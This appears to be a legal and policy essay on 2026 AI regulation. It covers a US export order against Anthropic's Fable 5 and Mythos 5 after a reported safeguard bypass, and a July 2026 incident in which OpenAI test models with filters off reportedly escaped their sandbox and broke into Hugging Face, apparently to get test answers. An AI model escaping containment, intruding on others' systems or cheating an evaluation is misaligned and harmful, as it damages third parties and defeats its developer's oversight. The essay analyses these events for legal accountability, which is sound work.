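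Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but they published no evidence. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This worry might help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

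Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and none had found a method that unlocked its cyber abilities broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer could promise perfect resistance to bypasses, and that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

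Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also publicly sided with the company.

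If the tests are right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the shutdown took from them. The government could still reasonably worry about a broader bypass, because Anthropic considered the model underlying Fable 5 too dangerous to offer without safeguards and expected that someone would eventually find a broad bypass. On that view, the Amazon report was a warning about the safeguards rather than a serious harm in itself. But that warning is a weak basis for an immediate worldwide order when the company was willing to talk and the known bypass exposed little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

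The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company.

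### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick eased the order on June 26. More than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, and their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access, including researchers the order had kept from using the model whose safeguards they were supposed to repair. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

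He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, describe what the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address the models' security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- tell the government about any malicious activity

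Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often.

These terms resemble a regulator's consent order, but with fewer protections for either side. A consent order normally has a fixed duration, and a company can contest its meaning in court. Anthropic's commitments had no published expiry date, and Lutnick did not define what would count as breaking them. Anthropic says it also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, which no export rule required. It agreed to this while its best product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

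### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order depended on an unusual reading of the regulations, under which a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as extending laws on technology transfers to the mere use of a model.

Commerce did not need an entry on the control list, because Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the regulations, and Fable 5's weights were almost certainly one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights could have stopped Anthropic from sending them abroad or giving its foreign engineers direct access to them. It would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

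To cut off those customers, Commerce had to treat access as a transfer. For a foreigner in the United States, that means showing that Anthropic "released" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic did not. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must actually reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet sees an answer but learns nothing about the weights.

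Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay argues that the deemed export rule leaves out object code even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, so the mere possibility of extraction should not turn access into a release.

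The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing a large program. A better answer is that distillation does not reveal the original weights. The rival ends up with a model that has different weights and imitates some of the original's behaviour. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, so the risk might justify limiting suspicious accounts that send questions in bulk, but hardly banning a Canadian lawyer who sends ten a day.

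Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat the model's answers as exports. Some information is controlled because people need it to develop or use a controlled item. For instance, the control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities so that somebody can fix them. If a hosted model wrote instructions for developing such software for a user in Moscow, the developer would have sent controlled technology abroad, much as if an employee had emailed it.

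Civil liability does not require intent, so under this theory every developer that hosts a model, not just Anthropic, would already have had a strong reason in 2024 to test whether the model could give controlled information to foreigners and to stop it from doing so. An open-weight developer would not have this reason, because users produce the answers on their own machines. Information that is already public would be exempt in either case.

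But it is a poor defence of the June order. The Harvard essay notes that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Nearly all of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with cyberattacks, and answers it had not yet written were at most potential technology. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations count only information "required" for a controlled item, while the statute uses "necessary". The regulations define "required" narrowly, so general programming advice would not qualify. Rozenshtein himself thought a blanket ban would be justified only as a precaution if Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked was the fact in dispute.

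### Whether the cited powers were broad enough

Even if access is an export, section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, wherever they were. A worldwide requirement on this ground had no precedent. The government could argue that a spy can open an account from Toronto as easily as from Beijing, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern a factual basis. But the same reasoning would let BIS require a licence worldwide for any useful online product. Section 744.6, on knowing support for foreign military intelligence, covers services and so would have been a more natural basis for action against particular users, though not for a ban on Canadians.

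The emerging-technology power raises a procedural problem. It covers technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational, and the statute provides for several agencies to help identify them and for the public to comment. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it. Sending a letter was not improper in itself, because the statute lets Commerce use interim controls and mentions informing a company that it needs a licence.

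Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That fairly describes how BIS usually handles "is informed" letters, but it does not explain when, or whether, anyone had identified Anthropic's models as an emerging technology under the statute.

The Harvard essay also argues that Anthropic could have invoked section 734.7 because Fable 5 was widely available. This looks like the weakest objection. The public could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could obtain its weights, so the company had not published them in the ordinary sense. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's strongest point, that its customers never received the model.

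The order was probably lawful as applied to a foreign engineer who could copy the weights, if Commerce could justify the risk of diversion, but probably unlawful as applied to a foreign student who could only type questions.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

An Anthropic customer took these arguments to court. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, while both models were still offline. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

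Legion argues that remote access is not a release, so the government exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the complaint relies on Legion's contractual right to use the model. Legion also invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, which forbids the president to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Fable 5's answers might qualify as informational materials, but Lutnick had not relied on that statute, and the Export Control Reform Act contains no such limit.

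Legion's case is harder to win than the textual arguments suggest. Businesses usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or poorly explained decisions, but Congress exempted export controls from that review. Legion therefore has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge to BIS under the second standard and explained that an ordinary legal error is not enough. BIS's opinions on cloud services would help Legion, but a judge could decide that the agency's reading of its rules was debatable rather than extreme.

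The government withdrew the order a week later, which created another obstacle for Legion because courts do not decide disputes that have ended. But the government cannot always avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the FBI had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Legion has a similar argument because Lutnick expressly reserved the right to restore the licence requirement.

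No ruling in the case had surfaced by early December 2026. Anthropic never sued over the export order, although it was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may conclude that negotiation is faster than litigation. Negotiation was faster for Anthropic, which had its models back in 18 days. The drawback is that no judge has decided whether Commerce can issue such an order again.

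### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

Members of Congress began trying to give BIS power over remote access before the dispute. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the export rules. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but not the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June.

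The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting chips they could not lawfully buy. But if a model's weights are an item subject to the rules, the same power could cover using the model over the internet. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the authority Lutnick assumed in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to proposals that never became law. BIS's opinions are better evidence because they show how it read the regulations for more than a decade.

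In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to chips without waiting for Congress. The same rule that repealed ECCN 4E091 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as an end-use control. Because the licence requirement applies to the shipment or transfer of the chip itself, BIS did not have to declare that renting a chip is an export.

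That method works much less well for a hosted model, because a developer can keep its weights on chips in Virginia and serve customers in a hundred countries without shipping anything. BIS can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a rival model, but the November rule does not require an American developer to check a model before offering it to the public.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

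An order to keep weights secret might also violate the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern 1990s export rules that required a licence to post strong encryption software online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the requirement was an unlawful restraint on a mathematician's speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By then the government had relaxed the rules, so neither case ended with a final judgment on how strictly it could control code.

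Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, whereas an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and even the developer can't read most of what they contain. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer's training choices affect what the model writes. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

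The government could still restrict model weights even if they count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat a model that helps build weapons similarly. The government would have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts are especially suspicious of licensing systems that let an official refuse permission without a clear standard, a deadline or prompt review by a judge, and an "is informed" letter provides none of these safeguards.

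No court has had to decide this for weights, because section 734.7 already lets developers publish them. To require a licence, BIS would have to amend that exclusion, as it once did for encryption. It would also have to act before the release, because a letter like Lutnick's, if sent three days after an open-weight release, could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

The speech claim over hosted access concerns the model's answers rather than its weights. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive speech, and they also lost access to Fable 5. The government could reply that its order did not apply to Americans and that Anthropic chose to disconnect everyone. That reply is less convincing if officials knew the company could not tell American users from foreign ones.

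### After the order

No second letter of this kind to an AI developer had surfaced by early December 2026, but the threat of one may have been enough to get developers to limit releases. On the day Lutnick eased the Mythos order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

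OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. But within days of the letter to Anthropic, an administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A developer that declined the voluntary review could now expect officials to consider sending it a similar letter.

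Anthropic also prepared for another such order. According to HSF Kramer, the company changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could comply by disconnecting only foreigners, but it would have to ask millions of people for their nationality before letting them use its chatbot.

In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to disclose the standards it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. A month earlier, Representative Ami Bera had asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

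## Duties to test, report and secure models that existing law did not impose

Export controls restrict a release only when officials decide to use them, and at the end of 2024 officials might not even have known that a new model existed. Suppose an American developer had just trained a very capable general-purpose model, had promised nothing about its safety, and planned to sell hosted access. Apart from one federal reporting order, which a new president revoked weeks later, American law let the company leave out all of the following:

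- testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks
- telling anyone if the model did something dangerous during a test
- protecting the weights from thieves
- disclosing that its own staff were already using the model
- withdrawing the model after release if it proved dangerous

Failing to test, report on or secure a model carried some risk of a negligence suit, but only if somebody was hurt. Trade secret law gave developers a commercial reason to guard their model weights, since it protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. But it did not require them to consider the harm a thief might do to others with a stolen model.

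Existing law also provided little basis for requiring a developer to withdraw a released model. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale, but it generally has no duty to recall the product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has undertaken one. Regulators could order recalls of cars and medical devices, but no agency had clear authority to recall a general chatbot.

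### The reporting order under the Defense Production Act

The exception was President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about its capacity. The order required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company developing a sufficiently powerful model. Until Commerce set its own threshold, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Hardly any model released by the end of 2024 had passed the higher figure, but the order also covered companies planning one that would.

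A company had to report its training plans, who held the weights, and how it protected the training process and the weights from attack. It also had to give the government the results of its red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The order therefore addressed testing and security only by requiring companies to describe what they did. A developer could comply by reporting that its security was poor, and one that had run no tests had no results to send. The order did not let officials stop a release, whatever the test results showed. Wilfully refusing to answer could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Only the threat of prison was likely to matter to a company spending $100 million on a model.

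The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025. A June 2026 order invited developers to show the government their models before release but did not require them to.

### What SB 1047 would have added

California came close to imposing most of the missing duties in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a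 "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill forbade release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required yearly independent audits and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about a safety incident.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but in August the legislature replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. Wiener argued that the bill was hardly a radical burden, because people could already sue developers whose models hurt them. Opponents who trusted existing law concluded from the same overlap that the duty was unnecessary.

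Wiener's side had the stronger argument, although the duty differed from existing negligence law more than its wording suggested. In a negligence case, an injured person has to sue, and the economic loss rule may exclude most of the damage from a cyberattack. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. Negligence law also had no equivalent to the bill's requirements for audits, a shutdown capability and 72-hour reports.

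SB 1047 was hardest on open-weight developers because its duty of care extended to modified versions of a model. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so even this bill would not have required a company to withdraw weights that other people had downloaded. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic concluded after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

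Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He thought it might give the public a false sense of security. His objection to the threshold was fair, but his preference for looking at use was less convincing, because rules based on use usually don't cover general-purpose models. Newsom did not claim that negligence law was enough, and he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

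### What later statutes had to supply

Later AI-specific statutes are a rough guide to what existing law lacked, because legislatures don't usually need a new statute to require what courts already enforce. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models fill the gaps in different ways.

| Duty missing in 2024 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
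| Test for dangerous capabilities | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| Secure the weights | Explain in the framework how the company protects unreleased weights | Keep an adequate level of cybersecurity |
| Disclose internal use | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Disputed |
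| Withdraw a published model | No duty | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It is much weaker than SB 1047 because it lets each large developer decide what its own framework requires. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published with an explainer on SB 53 for technical staff at AI labs, notes that the statute sets no minimum safety standard for these frameworks. A company must keep its commitments only until it changes the framework.

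New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal.

The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2, 2026. The Act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

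California's rule on internal use has the same flaw as that order's rule on testing. A developer must send a summary of any assessment it makes, so a developer that makes none has nothing to send. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that a reporting duty triggered only by a risk assessment encourages companies to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously, unless the law also sets a minimum.

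### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work, and it ran the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

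About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models and data. It announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, the company believed it was under criminal attack and had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI identified the models responsible as its own on July 21.

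General law is hard to apply to the incident because OpenAI had not sold or released anything to Hugging Face, promised it anything, or intended to access its servers.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, but no person intended the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that people would probably call it cyber-espionage if a foreign state had done the same thing.

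Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think a prosecutor could rely on a provision of the statute that mentions recklessness. On their theory, a company is reckless if it disables a powerful hacking model's safeguards and runs it in an environment with some connection to the outside. But the provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, and doing that badly does not mean it intended them to enter Hugging Face.

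The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close this gap, because in both cases the defendant meant to reach the computers that were affected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that copied itself across university and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. His conviction stood because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a car owner sue over a faulty software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to the car.

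Prosecutors could instead try to prove wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that a court can treat a company as knowing something if it consciously avoided confirming it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and taken deliberate steps not to find out. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. This might be wilful blindness if OpenAI saw the signs and chose not to look further, but missing them would be carelessness at most.

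A company can usually be held criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee committed it as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company had forbidden it. If courts treated AI agents like employees, OpenAI would face a serious risk of criminal liability. But software is not a legal person, and judges tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

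No court has ruled on intent when an AI agent acted without human direction. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* mentions the closest decision. On August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its hacking claim against Perplexity, whose shopping agents had entered Amazon customers' accounts. The ruling does little to help OpenAI, because Perplexity's agents were working for account holders who had let them in, while Hugging Face had not let anyone in.

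The executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove. Britain has a similar problem with its Computer Misuse Act of 1990. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can seriously damage computers. Even that offence might not cover agents that escaped from a test.

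### Civil claims that only some people can bring

The federal hacking statute also lets victims sue for their losses, but they must prove the same violation a prosecutor would, including intent. The statute expressly excludes claims over negligent software design, and OpenAI could invoke that exclusion if a claim were based on a badly built test environment.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company "knowingly" caused its agents to access Hugging Face's systems without permission, in breach of California's computer crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on a state civil statute, in effect since January 2026, which bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused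 the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

That civil statute may achieve less than LASST hopes. It stops a defendant from blaming the model, but the computer crime statute still requires proof that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. A defendant could also still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The civil statute would be more useful in a negligence case, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove knowledge and the company might otherwise use that defense.

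LASST must also show that it lost money or property, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gives this argument some support. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue over staff time it diverted to counter a threat to its existing mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST is seeking an order against further unauthorised access, not damages.

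Hugging Face would have a fairly good negligence claim. A company generally owes reasonable care to people whom its own activity endangers, and unlike in the Florida State University case, no criminal's act came between OpenAI's conduct and the injury. Switching off the filters was not necessarily careless, because a test with them on would not measure what the model could do. The claim would depend mainly on how well OpenAI contained and monitored its agents. Xinhua reports that the company has since introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. California courts would not admit those changes to prove negligence, but the changes suggest that better precautions were available.

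OpenAI could argue that its competitors had similar incidents. LawAI lists four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed outside systems without permission during testing, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May. A jury might infer that even careful laboratories could not prevent such accidents, or that none of them was careful enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider the technology socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the norms for safe testing are still forming. The economic loss rule might also limit what Hugging Face could recover, depending on whether a court treated compromised servers as damaged property.

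No court is likely to answer these questions soon, because Hugging Face, the company with the clearest negligence claim, decided not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and a full record of what the models had done. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that he also credited OpenAI with cooperating, and that OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber tools. That may be a sensible outcome for Hugging Face, but it leaves other companies without a ruling from this dispute on how carefully a laboratory must run such tests.

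### Whether anyone had to be told

Older law imposed a reporting duty mainly on the victim of a breach. Every American state requires companies to notify people when someone gains access to certain kinds of personal information the companies hold, but these laws do not require the intruder to report the breach. If the five datasets contained such information, Hugging Face might have had to notify the people affected.

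Even SB 53, which was written for developers, probably did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena find that three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

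Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably met the first of these conditions, since the agents evaded restrictions and used stolen answers, although an agent that tries every available route is not obviously deceiving anyone. The incident could also meet the second condition, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest to establish, because nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited. LawAI also concludes that the incident "likely did not qualify". California would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway, since the law asks only for a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

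SB 1047 would have been more likely to require a report. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, and both fit the Hugging Face case. The incident would still have had to increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody would have had to decide whether the agents were being deceptive.

Later events suggest that voluntary disclosure leaves a lot out. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The others became known because a state with subpoena powers had asked. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that in some cases the agents reached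 employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Anthropic found its first incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its test records. Cohen and colleagues write that two of the three organisations involved had not noticed anything. They could hardly have sued over an intrusion they did not know about, so in such cases liability after harm depends on a report that nobody is required to make.

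### A power to block releases

In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the United States and China agree to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any release. Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Among other things, it would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. No statute let state attorneys general order OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in. They could only ask it to stop until it could show the tests were safe, a request recorded in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

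The argument for letting the government block a model is that courts award damages only after a catastrophe, and some developers couldn't pay them. The government's order to Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also showed that officials will block a model without a suitable statute. A new law could at least set a standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. An essay in Lawfare argues that export controls already work as a kill switch without proper safeguards. It also warns against concluding from the Hugging Face incident simply that AI needs regulation.

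Those who consider such duties premature point to how fast the technology changes. Ball, who would protect certified developers from suits over their customers' misuse, argues that any threshold written today will soon cover ordinary models from small companies. He also points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so it is unclear what counts as a new release and what a regulator would be approving. He would prefer oversight of the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices, and he doubts that a central agency could keep up.

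His objection to regulating individual models is strong, and the July incident supports it. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release OpenAI had already delayed at the government's request. Customers could not use it, but OpenAI's researchers could still test it with the filters off, so a power to block releases would not have helped Hugging Face. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities, on its own, might even lead to more experiments of the kind that went wrong.

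But Ball's alternative would not have helped much either. The July accident involved no customer misuse, so a developer worried about that kind of accident would gain no protection by getting certified.

The case for waiting is much weaker for incident reports than for a blocking power. An official can receive a report without having to decide how dangerous a model must be to justify blocking it, a question on which experts disagree. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report surprising or dangerous events before anyone is hurt and to report periodically on unreleased models, while letting them keep commercial secrets confidential. Someone must also be able to act on the reports. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what an agency may pass on, so an Illinois office could receive a warning about a national security risk and be unable to share it.
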